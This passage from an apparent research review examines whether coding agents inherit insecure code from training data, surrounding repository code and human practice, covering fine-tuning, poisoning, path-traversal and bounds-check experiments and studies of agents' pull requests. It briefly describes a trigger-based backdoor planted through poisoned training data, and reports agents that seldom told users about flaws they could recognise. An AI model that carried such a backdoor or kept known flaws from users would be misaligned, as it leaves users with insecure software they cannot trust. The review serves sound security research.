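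It is also unclear how far the result applies to today's coding agents, whose models have far more than 1.3 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at telling careful from careless code in its training data, and so might respond differently to the flawed examples.

The experiment also changed only the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which 87% were code and 10% were English text from GitHub and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Both fine-tuned models therefore started with any insecure habits learned from that material, which would make the experiment understate the effect of cleaning a whole corpus. But the experiment could also overstate the effect, because it tested the models straight after fine-tuning, on functions from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Commercial models are trained further on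 instructions and rewards, which could weaken the influence of any particular set of examples.

The researchers did only one training run on each version of the data, and they did not test removing the same number of functions at random. Random removal probably would have made little difference, because cleaning took out only 6% of the data. So the experiment is good evidence that insecure examples cause a substantial share of the insecure code that a small model writes after fine-tuning, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of that share for a commercial agent.

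### A much weaker test of the same idea

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tried a similar experiment with an older model, CodeT5, and a different analyser, Bandit, which looks for common security problems. Bandit flagged 6,965 (about 6%) of 113,811 Python functions from a public dataset. Xia and Alalfi trained one model on all the functions and another on the 106,846 that passed.

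The result might have supported the larger study if either model had been able to program well enough. Xia and Alalfi gave each model five short descriptions of security-sensitive functions, three times each. Each model gave identical answers all three times for each description, so they had in effect five answers per model, most of them incorrect. Neither model wrote any encryption when asked to encrypt some text. When asked to run a shell command, each got stuck in a loop, one repeating two lines 54 times and the other 28 times.

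The database task gave a clearer contrast. The model trained on everything made the common mistake of inserting the user's name directly into the query. The model trained on filtered functions used placeholders, which keep the name separate from the query, although it repeated the same condition many times and its output needed correcting. We would expect this difference if models imitate their training data, but one pair of answers could easily differ by chance. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak. Security ratings also aren't meaningful for incorrect programs, because a program that fails to run any command will avoid running an attacker's command even if it was written insecurely.

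### How the amount of flawed code matters

If flawed training examples cause flawed output, flaws in the output should become more common as the share of flawed examples rises. Improta and colleagues tested only two levels, 4.98% flagged functions and none, so their results can't show how the effect grows between those levels or above 4.98%.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants bad examples in a training set so that the model learns from them. Improta and colleagues describe a 2024 data-poisoning study in which Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on fewer than 700 functions and varied the percentage that were vulnerable. As that percentage rose, the models wrote vulnerable code more often, and the increase was more than proportional.

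This pattern makes a causal explanation more convincing, because an accident in one training run would be unlikely to produce a steady rise across several. There is little reason to assume that the same curve holds for ordinary training data, where it would mean that halving the share of insecure code more than halves the insecure output. Each planted example in a set of 700 functions is a noticeable part of what the model learns during fine-tuning, whereas the flaws in an ordinary corpus are spread among millions of functions and compete with many correct ways to do the same task.

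### Claims about training data that nobody tested

Controlled experiments are a small part of the literature. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of training data and of model-generated code. Of these, 67 report a link between the two, and ten of those concern vulnerable code. The review does not count how many papers tested the link, but it says that few isolate one property of a dataset while holding the model and the conditions of use constant.

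Some of the ten papers on vulnerable code connect training data and output only loosely. The 2021 Codex paper proposed its "bad habits" idea without testing it. Another paper found that GitHub Copilot reproduced vulnerable code more often than the corrected versions. A third searched a training corpus and found 19,944 files with known vulnerabilities that later versions had fixed. The Copilot study measured only what a model writes, and the corpus search only what a model could have learned. Connecting the two takes an experiment that changes the corpus and then measures the output.

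Another of the ten papers ran such an experiment. The researchers added malicious examples to a model's training data, each written in a chip-design language and containing a trigger. The trained model then produced the malicious design when the trigger appeared in a request. This shows that a model can learn a particular flaw from planted examples, and that it can have a low average rate of flaws yet still produce one reliably in the right context. The experiment does not show how much a model learns from programmers' accidental mistakes scattered through a corpus.

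In other papers, the link to training data is only the researchers' interpretation. One paper, described by He and colleagues, found structural faults in generated code and suggested that uncurated public code was the reason. Another compared generated and human code on robustness, the ability to cope with bad input and other disruptions. The generated code was at least as robust in 94.2% of cases, and the researchers suggested that the model had learned from its training data to check inputs. Both explanations are plausible, but because training data can explain good code as easily as bad, they need testing before they count as findings.

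Such guesses can also be wrong about which data is responsible. Codex, which was built on the earlier text model GPT-3, sometimes wrote biased comments about groups of people, similar to GPT-3's. The bias may have come from GPT-3's training on ordinary text rather than from the GitHub code that Codex learned from later. The GitHub comments examined for the Codex paper did not show the same associations, according to He and colleagues.

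In a recent study, Blain and Noiseux gave 500 security-sensitive tasks to seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and their analyser found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 answers. In C, the models' code often allocated memory without checking the size calculation for integer overflow. Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned this from C code online, which they say overwhelmingly lacks the check. They did not test this explanation or report how often public C code includes the check.

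The paper's main argument is that telling the models to write secure code barely helped. In a smaller test with 50 tasks and five models, the instruction lowered the vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%, and the rate for memory requests hardly changed. A habit that persists despite instructions could well come from training data. It could also come from post-training that rewards programs for passing tests, since ordinary tests rarely use numbers large enough to expose the missing check in memory requests. C itself may also contribute, because the shortest way to request memory omits that check.

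Blain and Noiseux also gave 89 pieces of provably vulnerable code back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable, so most of these flaws did not come from a lack of security knowledge. But the review test can't distinguish between a model that learned the careless version as the normal way to write C and one that learned that the extra check isn't rewarded.

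Researchers can also run controlled experiments on pre-training. He and colleagues describe a team that continued a model's pre-training on code, keeping the model, the amount of training and the other data constant. When the team removed samples that failed to compile, the model wrote more correct programs. The same experiment with insecure code would address a major gap in Improta and colleagues' study, which changed only the fine-tuning data.

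### One flaw, from a 2010 snippet to 1,756 projects

Another approach is to trace one insecure piece of code through the tutorials and forums that models learn from, then ask models for the same kind of program and see whether the flaw comes back.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) did this with a small web server written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The server sends visitors files, such as a site's pages and images, from one folder. It joins the path in the requested web address to the folder's name and sends whatever file it finds there.

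Two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder". If the public folder is `/home/myapp/` and an attacker requests `../../etc/passwd`, the server goes up two folders and sends `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. The attacker can use the same method to read any other file the server has permission to open, including one that exposes its settings and any passwords stored there. Security researchers call this path traversal. A safe server would check that the final path is still inside the public folder, or refuse any request that contains two dots.

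Universiteit Leiden's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) reports that Akhoundali, a doctoral student there, came across the vulnerable code on GitHub and saw nothing wrong with it at first glance. The oldest copy the researchers found was a snippet shared on GitHub in 2010, which other users marked as a favourite 543 times and copied 204 times. The code later appeared in the Mozilla developer community's documentation from 2015 to 2022, and in Stack Overflow answers and several Node.js courses. One of the Stack Overflow questions had more than 758,000 views.

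In 2012, a programmer commented on the original snippet that it was vulnerable, and others said so in 2014 and 2018. Each time the code was left unchanged, and some users, including one who had tested it, insisted that it was safe. On Stack Overflow, another programmer suspected the flaw in 2016 but could not confirm it, and people again assumed that the code was safe.

Akhoundali and colleagues think the tests failed because web browsers and curl, a common command-line tool for making web requests, remove the two dots from an address before sending it, so the dangerous request never reaches the server. A programmer has to give curl a special option to send the address unchanged, but an attacker can use any program they like.

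The flaw is an unusual case of human carelessness because some people did test for it, and their test wrongly indicated that the code was safe. A coding agent that tested its own server with curl in the normal way would get the same misleading result, so agents could repeat the mistake even if they tested everything they wrote.

To find out how far the code had spread, the researchers searched GitHub for files containing the relevant terms and found candidates in 40,546 projects. Semgrep flagged 8,397 files as possibly vulnerable. The researchers then tried to start each of those programs in an isolated environment and attack it. They had placed a file with random contents outside the public folder and counted an attack as successful only if the server sent that file back.

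Of the 4,489 programs that started, 1,756 sent the file. Because these vulnerabilities are confirmed, the count is much more reliable than one from a static analyser alone. It is probably too low, because GitHub limits how many search results it returns and 3,908 suspicious programs did not start automatically. When the researchers started 30 of the most popular of these by hand, nine were vulnerable.

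The researchers sent full details and a proposed fix to 464 projects, but only 63 fixed the flaw. Some maintainers replied that they used the code only for testing or no longer maintained it. An abandoned project counts as much as a live one in a model's training data, unless the model's developer filters it out.

### What chatbots wrote when asked for the same server

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked chatbots to write a file server. In some conversations, they first asked for a server without mentioning security, then asked the chatbot to make it secure. In others, they asked for a secure server from the start. They repeated each conversation ten times per chatbot, for 80 answers at each step, and attacked the resulting programs.

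When the request did not mention security, 76 of the 80 servers were vulnerable, and 42 were still vulnerable after the researchers asked for them to be made secure. When the researchers asked for security from the start, 56 of 80 were vulnerable. A general request for secure code therefore helped but usually did not fix the problem.

The test covered eight chatbots or chatbot settings. The paper discusses four by name: GPT-3.5 and Copilot's creative, balanced and precise modes. GPT-3.5 and the balanced mode never produced a secure server, while the precise mode did best when asked to repair its first attempt.

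The researchers conclude that the chatbots have learned the vulnerable code. This is likely, because the snippet was popular in the public code and forum discussions that the models learn from. But the test did not change any training data. A programmer who had never seen the 2010 snippet could also make the same mistake, because joining the folder's name to the requested path is the obvious way to write such a server. The researchers report whether each answer was vulnerable, but not how closely it resembled the snippet. Shared distinctive details, such as variable names or the order of steps, would have been better evidence of copying.

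It is also hard to say whether the chatbots did worse than people. The 1,756 vulnerable projects don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many programmers wrote a similar server safely. A model that writes the flaw 95% of the time is close to ordinary practice if most such servers are vulnerable, but if most are safe, it usually makes a mistake that most programmers avoid. The request also ruled out outside libraries. Established libraries for serving files usually include protection against path traversal, so a chatbot free to choose one might have avoided the problem.

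GPT-3.5 also dates from 2022 and is several generations behind the models in current coding agents, so the 95% should not be taken as their rate. In the nearest newer result, Blain and Noiseux found vulnerabilities in 56% of answers to tasks involving database queries, file paths or shell commands. That rate combines three kinds of flaw, and the seven models tested do not include the best ones now available, so it does not show how often a current agent would write the Node.js flaw. When Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven of the vulnerabilities, all the attacks worked except one on a file path, which a recent version of Python blocked.

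### Whether models also learn the warnings

The objections to the 2010 snippet were public too, so a model could have learned the warning along with the code. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave 300 Stack Overflow questions containing insecure code to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 and checked whether the models mentioned the problem. None of the questions asked about security. For half of them, Stack Overflow users had pointed out the flaw in a reply.

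On average, the models warned about 30% of the flaws that users had pointed out and 13.7% of those that users had not. This gap would be expected if models learn warnings from the replies in their training data. But the flaws that people noticed may simply have been easier to see. The researchers had also renamed variables and rearranged code in the second group to make it less familiar, which may have made the flaws harder to recognise. The study measured warnings about users' code, so the models might have done better or worse when writing their own.

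Path traversal was one of the flaws that the models mentioned at most once. If models learn caution from what programmers write, they would learn little about a flaw that most programmers thought was safe.

### No experiment on unsafe actions

All of these experiments concern code, and none tests whether training data causes unsafe actions. Improta and colleagues trained their model on single functions without comments, so the training set contained no setup guides, and the model had no tools for installing anything. The review by He and colleagues covers only problems in a model's output, which excludes the steps an agent takes while working.

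The closest result in the review is about package hallucination, where a model recommends a package that doesn't exist. Fine-tuning made two open models hallucinate packages less often, although they also solved fewer programming problems afterwards. So training examples can change which package names a model writes. But an agent can write a correct name and still install the package without checking it. To test whether agents learn that habit from people, researchers would have to vary how often the training data shows someone checking a package before installing it, and none of these experiments did that.

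## Repository experiments: do agents copy weaknesses from the code around them?

Repository experiments keep the model and the task the same and change the code the model can read while it works. If the model then writes more insecure code, the difference may come from context copying but cannot come from its training, which has not changed.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of this experiment with GitHub Copilot. They asked it to complete a Python function that removes an email address from a database, and checked whether an attacker could insert commands into the query. Six of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When they added another database function above the incomplete one, none of 18 suggestions was vulnerable if the added function was written safely, and 17 of 18 were if it was written unsafely. Fourteen other changes to the prompt,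 such as misspelling words or naming a different author, each produced between 4 and 13 vulnerable suggestions out of about 25.

This experiment covered only one function and one kind of flaw, and the researchers put the unsafe example in the prompt. A coding agent chooses which files to open, so it might never read an unsafe function elsewhere in the project, or it might read the function and notice the problem.

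### The same task in secure and insecure repositories

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this with current agents. They prepared versions of a repository that differed only in whether code related to the task was secure. The agent received the same request in each version, and the researchers tested its work in the same way. Their measure was:

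score = share of attempts that work and in which the security tests find no weakness

If 60 of 100 attempts work and the tests find a weakness in 20 of those, the score is 40%. An agent therefore cannot score well with a program that does nothing.

The first setting has 96 tasks: 24 web services, each in four programming languages. The agent writes a service's server code in a folder beside up to five finished services, and it doesn't need anything from them. The tests check whether the new service works and then attack it, for example by requesting a file outside the permitted folder. The researchers also ran each task with no other services present, so they could measure the harm from insecure examples separately from the benefit of secure ones.

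The second setting uses real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card library OpenSC. The researchers chose 20 places that once had a memory-safety flaw, which let the program read or write outside the memory reserved for it. They removed the code there, described what it should do and asked the agent to fill the gap. They used two versions of the surrounding project, one in which similar code contained the protective check and one in which it did not. An attempt counted as working if the project built successfully, a much weaker requirement than in the first setting. It counted as secure if the input that had triggered the original flaw no longer did so.

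Editing the similar code could have accidentally changed the result of the security test. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues put the original flawed code and then the official fix into both versions of each repository. In both versions, the flawed code failed the test and the fixed code passed.

### How much the surrounding code mattered

GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each web service three times. Insecure neighbouring code lowered their scores by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbouring code, and secure neighbouring code raised them by 4.4. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 12.5 points higher with secure neighbouring code than with insecure code.

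The 3.4-point drop is weak evidence by itself. It amounts to about ten of each agent's 288 attempts, and random variation could easily move the three-agent average by about two points. All three agents got worse when the surrounding code was insecure and better when it was secure, which is more convincing, and the full gap of 7.8 points is hard to attribute to chance.

In the C and C++ projects, five agents scored an average of 35.4 points lower when the related code was insecure than when it was secure, with gaps ranging from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0% with secure related code and 42.0% with insecure code. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also did worse in the insecure repositories.

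Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger here because an agent has to read the surrounding code to fill in what is missing, whereas it can write a new web service without reading the existing code. The choice of tasks probably contributed too. Of 804 candidate flaws that developers had fixed by changing a single function, only 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of these by hand and chose 20. The 35.4-point gap therefore applies to tasks where the project contains closely similar code, and it would probably be smaller for the average programming task. The C and C++ tasks also had no neutral version, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to bad examples making the agent's code worse rather than good examples improving it.

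### A missing bounds check

One of the OpenSC tasks shows how a flaw spreads. The agent had to complete a function that chooses where to put a new file on a smart card. The function copies the parent folder's path, appends a two-byte number for the new file and, if that location is taken, increases the number and tries again.

The program stores the path in a fixed-size block of memory. Suppose the block holds 16 bytes and the parent's path already fills 15. Adding two more bytes writes one byte past the end, into memory that may belong to something else. A safe function checks the length first and stops with an error if there isn't enough room. The task description did not mention this limit.

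OpenSC already had a function that did the same job for another type of card. This function contained the length check in the secure repository but not in the insecure one, which used the researchers' version of the function. In both published runs, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project, found the function and wrote that it would reuse its logic. The resulting code was the same in both runs except for the check, and the version without it crashed in the researchers' test.

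In the successful run, GPT-5.6 Sol copied the check along with its exact error message, and said beforehand that it was applying the block "verbatim". It seems to have succeeded because the secure repository had better code to copy, not because it was more careful there.

### Agents copy particular flaws

An agent might also take insecure code as a sign that nobody on the project cares about security, and write less secure code in general. In that case, nearby code that stores passwords insecurely should make the agent's database queries less secure too.

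Sun and colleagues had agents write a new service alongside code whose weaknesses could not occur in that service. The effect on security was small and inconsistent, even though the agents had been told to follow the existing style. In another test, the neighbouring code had only one kind of weakness, and the agents mainly introduced more of that kind. The largest increases were in badly protected passwords, access to files outside the permitted folder, and web pages that run an attacker's script. The agents therefore seem to reuse specific patterns that fit the task, and there is little sign that insecure surrounding code makes them careless overall.

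### Telling agents to follow or distrust existing code

Users often ask an agent to match the style of a project. When Sun and colleagues added such an instruction to the web-service tasks, secure neighbours helped more and insecure ones did more harm. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap widened for all five agents, reaching 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. With this instruction, five neighbours also had a larger effect than one, whether they were secure or insecure.

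The researchers also tried warning the agents: "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." In the C and C++ projects, this narrowed the gap for every agent but did not close it. In the web services, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to its score with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, and left GPT-5.6 Sol's loss unchanged.

Agents also gained less from secure neighbouring code when warned than when told to follow the existing style. To keep only the good patterns, an agent would have to judge each piece of code before using it. Sun and colleagues think the warning instead made agents rely less on existing code of every kind, so they lost some good examples along with the bad ones.

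A general reminder to follow security best practices also narrowed the gap without closing it. With this reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol passed every test in the secure C and C++ repositories but only 68% in the insecure ones. Once agents had the reminder, secure neighbouring code added little or nothing to the web-service scores, because the reminder had already raised the scores without neighbouring code and left less room for improvement.

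Explicit warnings also had little effect on older tools. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied commented-out code, which programmers disable but leave in the file, in *Comment Traps*. They removed 1,000 flawed passages from Python files, put each one back nearby as a comment and asked the AI coding tools Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. The tools ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they reproduced the original flaw 21% to 25% more often than without the comment. Marking the comment as "Vulnerable" did not remove the effect, and telling the tools not to refer to the comment reduced the number of flaws by at most 22%.

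Only 207 of those 1,000 flaws were security weaknesses, and the tools reproduced these less often than several other kinds. As a control, the experiment also tested unrelated, faultless code in a comment. The tools produced fewer flaws with this code than with the flawed code, so the extra text alone cannot explain the increase.

### What agents said about their own flaws

An agent might copy a flaw because it doesn't recognize it as one. To test this, Sun and colleagues returned to vulnerable code that three agents had written in the insecure C and C++ repositories. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked the agent whether its code contained any bugs and why it had written the code that way.

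On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. In 76.5%, they said they had followed other code, which had a similar weakness. They seldom raised the problem unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

Lack of knowledge is therefore not the main cause, which agrees with Blain and Noiseux's finding that models recognised most of their own vulnerable programs on review. The 69.9% may still overstate what the agents knew while writing, because asking about bugs hints that there are some. Sun and colleagues also asked only agents whose code was flawed, so we can't tell how often agents would wrongly report this bug in safe code.

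A model's explanation of its code calls for more caution, because it can be plausible without identifying what caused the model to write the code that way. The model generates the explanation from the conversation so far, which includes the similar function it opened. Another model could read the same record and give the same explanation without having written any of the code.

The experiments also provide better evidence than the agents' own explanations. Changing only the related code changed the results, and in the OpenSC example the agent named the function it was about to copy before it wrote anything. A rough calculation also supports the explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58% of its attempts in insecure repositories and 9% in secure ones, so secure code nearby would have prevented about 84% of its failures in the insecure repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the three agents questioned,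 but this figure is close to the 76.5% that they reported.

So the agents are probably right about which code they followed, but their explanations are less useful for understanding why they follow existing code so readily. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents put consistency with the project ahead of security. But an agent can make that trade-off only if it notices the flaw while writing, and the lack of warnings suggests that it often may not. The researchers could not check this in the agents' reasoning, which was readable only for GLM 5.3.

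### When flawed surroundings do harm without copying

Bad code in the prompt can also lead to bad output without the model copying it. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a test in which small models had to finish programs that already contained a possible error. Their success rates fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%. The models often failed to react to the error and wrote the same continuation as they would have after correct code, and this continuation no longer worked with the altered beginning.

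*Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the next-edit suggestions an editor offers while a person types, has a similar problem because it lacks a control. The study put insecure code into different parts of the context given to the model behind one such editor. The model repeated an unsafe database query from the user's recent edits in 33 of 100 runs, and an unsafe way of handling file paths from another file in all 100.

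These rates do not show that other files have more influence than recent edits, because the researchers used a different weakness for each source. The 100% figure may not show copying, because the chatbots that Akhoundali and colleagues tested usually produced this kind of path flaw without a bad example in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues would have needed to run the same cases with a safe file in place of the unsafe one to measure how much the context contributed.

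### A study that found almost no effect

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against context copying. The researchers showed six models either the vulnerable or the corrected version of 200 C and C++ functions, asked them to write a new function, and checked it for the same type of weakness. This test is simpler than Sun and colleagues' because the model sees one function and answers once, with no repository to explore.

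The new function had the weakness in 48.7% of cases after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a corrected one. The difference was not statistically significant for any model. Wu and colleagues conclude that modern models resist learning vulnerabilities from a single example.

The task may explain much of the difference from the repository experiments. Wu and colleagues' main prompt asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different field and did not copy the original logic. Sun and colleagues also found little effect when the flaws in the surrounding code did not fit the task. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues report similar results with prompts that asked the models to imitate the example closely.

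Their method of detecting weaknesses could also have hidden an effect. They asked a language model to judge whether the new code was vulnerable, and they show elsewhere in the paper that models are poor at this. If a judge were right 63% of the time about both safe and unsafe code, a real gap of 13 points would shrink to about 3. The vulnerable example also increased the measured rate of vulnerable code for all six models, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The study is reasonable evidence against a large effect under these conditions, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Sun and colleagues' attacks on running programs are a more reliable test.

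### Inheriting flaws without learning them

Sun and colleagues ran the same trained model on both versions of each repository, so a difference in training data cannot explain the gap. An agent can find and reuse a function that lacks a length check even if it never saw that omission in training.

All five projects are public, so the agents may well have seen them in training. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned recalling the original code in 64% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its attempts but failed because the test environment had no internet access. Nobody checked whether GLM 5.3 remembered the code correctly. Changing the files the agents were given still had a large effect on what they wrote, whatever they remembered.

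Agents can therefore repeat programmers' careless mistakes without having learned them from training data. For example, a programmer leaves out a check, and years later an agent copies the flawed code into a new function. Correcting the old function would probably prevent this, but filtering insecure code out of the training data would not.

Agents may match surrounding code because buggy code in their training data is often followed by more buggy code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models can do worse, gives this as the likely reason that Codex wrote worse programs after buggy examples. Chen and colleagues had expected that result because of how Codex was trained. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had merely confused the model, since GitHub contains plenty of similar mistakes.

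If this is right, agents imitate a general pattern in human code, where each new piece of a project usually resembles the last. They would have learned this from good projects as much as from bad ones, and it is useful most of the time. Post-training could teach the same tendency, because users generally want new code to fit their project and reusing a function that already works is a good way to pass tests. None of these experiments varied the training, so they cannot show which stage is responsible.

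These experiments also measured only insecure code. Agents could copy the pattern of a setup script that installs packages from an unfamiliar server, like that of a function with a missing check, but that would need its own test.

How often an agent writes insecure code depends partly on the project it works on. Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only in the secure C and C++ repositories would judge it much safer than someone who tested it only in the insecure ones. Sun and colleagues warn that flaws could also accumulate over time, as each copied flaw becomes another example for the next agent. But they tested only a single contribution, and secure code spread too, so whether a project became more or less secure would depend on what it already contained and how much of that someone corrected.

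## Records of agents at work, and comparisons with human developers

Experiments with training data and repositories examine the code that models write. Logs also record the commands that agents run, so researchers can search them for unsafe actions. Pull requests contain less detail, but researchers can use them to compare agents with people who work on the same projects.

### Insecure actions in setup tasks

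*When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025), a Microsoft study, analysed agents' logs from 93 setup tasks, such as configuring a database or resolving a project's dependencies. The agents ran on OpenHands, an open-source harness, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude Sonnet, the newest from May 2025. They worked in an isolated container and received no extra security instructions. Of their 12,462 actions, 228 (1.8%) counted as insecure. Runs averaged 27 actions, and 94 of the 455 (21%) had at least one insecure action.

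Experts classified 500 actions by hand and found 18 insecure ones. The researchers used these examples to refine a prompt for GPT-4o, which then labelled every action in the logs. On the 500 examples, GPT-4o caught 11 of the 18 insecure actions and raised no false alarms, but this may overstate its accuracy because the researchers had refined the prompt on them. If GPT-4o missed a similar share elsewhere, about 3% of all actions were insecure. Kozak and colleagues say most of the misses were ambiguous cases that might be acceptable in a test environment.

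The definition of "insecure" matters more than these errors. GPT-4o had instructions to treat ordinary use of pip or npm as secure unless it introduced an explicit vulnerability, such as a package with known flaws. It also had to count following the task's instructions as secure, and to choose "secure" when in doubt. It saw only the task, the agent's reasoning and the action, so it could not look a package up. An agent could therefore install a stranger's package without checking it and still have none of its actions labelled insecure. This makes the 21% weak evidence of how often agents install software carelessly.

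The flagged actions fell into four main groups. These shares combine the figures for the five models:

| Kind of action | Share of flagged actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing secrets | 67% | Typing a database password into a command |
| Granting overly broad permissions | 20% | Letting every user on the machine change a folder |
| Running downloaded code unchecked | about 7% | Sending an install script from the web straight to the shell |
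| Disabling a protection | about 5% | Turning off the check on a server's identity |

All four have familiar human counterparts. Encryption keys written into code were among the weaknesses that Fischer and colleagues looked for on Stack Overflow. Turning off the identity check exposes a remote login much as the empty trust manager exposes an app. Two of the published examples of unchecked scripts install the programming tools uv and RVM from those projects' own sites. Many projects recommend this kind of command to their users, so an agent that runs one may be following the project's instructions.

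But nobody gave the same 93 tasks to human programmers, so the study can't show whether people would take these shortcuts more or less often. Some of the flagged actions were also fairly harmless in context. In two of the published examples, the exposed password is `benchmark_pass`, a throwaway that a careful programmer might also type into a command.

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest share of insecure runs (27%) and GPT-4o the lowest (16%). The two models had almost the same rate of insecure actions, but Claude 4 Sonnet took more than twice as many actions per run, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. For every model, runs without an insecure action were more likely to succeed. Insecure shortcuts therefore did not clearly help agents succeed, although difficult tasks could have caused both the shortcuts and the failures.

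Lack of knowledge does not explain most of the flagged actions. When the researchers returned to them and reminded the agent about security just before it acted, it chose a secure action 65% of the time on average, as judged by the same detector.

### Risky settings in agents' pull requests

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined pull requests that agents had submitted to real projects on GitHub, using the public AIDev collection. They searched only files where a mistake is especially dangerous, such as shell scripts, build settings and files that may hold secrets. This left 16,112 file changes in 4,022 pull requests. The researchers used two language models to check the added lines for security smells, which are patterns that suggest a risk without proving that an attacker could exploit it. They then compared the models' combined findings with human labels on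 376 changes. About 91% of the models' flags were correct, and the models detected 78% of the smells that people had found.

The models flagged 38.9% of the pull requests that touched risky files. This figure measures something different from the 21% in the Microsoft study. Of the 8,701 smells, 82.3% concerned the software supply chain. Sakib and colleagues explain that these were mostly tools installed without a fixed version and components identified by a movable label. The publisher of such a component can later attach the label to different code, which the project will run at its next build even if nobody has looked at it.

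These settings are closer to careless installation than most of what Kozak and colleagues flagged. But without a comparable count for human developers, it is unclear whether agents choose them unusually often. Agents may also be copying movable labels already used in other files in the same project.

Sakib and colleagues found 74 genuine, live passwords and other secrets in these agent pull requests. People had introduced 50 of them, and reviewers and security tools reported only 14 of the 74. Pull requests attributed to an agent can include commits from the person supervising it, which makes all such data harder to interpret. We can't conclude that people are more careless with secrets than agents are, because we don't know how much of the code each wrote.

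### Known-vulnerable versions chosen by agents and people

AIDev also contains human pull requests, which make direct comparisons possible. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, extracted 117,062 changes to the files that list a project's dependencies. For every package that an author had added or updated, they checked whether that version had a publicly known vulnerability when the author opened the pull request:

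| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable choices | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a safe version available | 87% | 83% |
| Share of those needing a major upgrade to fix | 37% | 13% |

Agents made vulnerable choices at 1.5 times the human rate. At the human rate, they would have made about 617 such choices, roughly 300 fewer than they did. For both agents and people, a lookup would have found a safe version in most of these cases. The vulnerabilities that people introduced were more often critical (23% compared with 12%).

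The major upgrades may help explain the agents' higher rate. The first number in a package's version usually changes only when its developers make an incompatible change, so a version that needs a major upgrade to fix a flaw is often old. A model can reproduce version numbers from its training data, and some of those versions will have had flaws disclosed since. The programmer who wrote the number may have picked the newest release available at the time. In that case, the agent would have inherited outdated information rather than a careless habit, although a check would have exposed the problem. Agents may also have chosen old versions because the rest of the project needed them. Singla and colleagues did not test either explanation.

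They also subtracted the number of vulnerable choices from the number of changes that removed a vulnerability. People made 1,975 fixes, for a net gain of 1,316, while agents made 826, for a net loss of 98. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, because maintainers may have kept the job of updating old packages for themselves. The human pull requests contained almost ten dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for the agents', so the two groups were evidently doing different kinds of work.

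*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) reports that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests from AIDev, or about 350, added a dependency. Singla and colleagues, however, counted about 24,000 dependencies added by agents. The two results are hard to reconcile unless a few very large pull requests account for most of the additions or the studies count additions differently. If a few pull requests do account for most of them, the gap between 2.46% and 1.64% is less certain than the large totals suggest, because choices within one pull request are not independent.

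When agents added a dependency in Twist and Zhang's sample, they specified a version 75% of the time. Specifying a version makes later builds more predictable, but that version can still be vulnerable.

### Comparisons of insecure code

People have compared AI-written code with human code since the first commercial assistants appeared. One early study found that GitHub Copilot reproduced programmers' vulnerable code more often than their corrected versions. Because the study started from known human mistakes, it could not show whether Copilot or a typical programmer would write more flaws in ordinary work.

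Other researchers compared people who had an assistant with people who did not. *Lost at C* (2022) describes a trial that randomly assigned some of its 58 computer science students to use a Codex-based assistant. Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that people with an assistant wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the more sceptical participants, who worked harder to guide the assistant, wrote code with fewer flaws. Random assignment is an advantage over records of real work, but a person made the final decisions in both groups, so these experiments measure how an assistant affects a programmer's work, not how an autonomous agent compares with a programmer.

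*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used AIDev to attempt that comparison. The human sample was 4,027 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025, from 810 repositories where agents had also contributed. Kraishan searched the added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for eight kinds of security smell.

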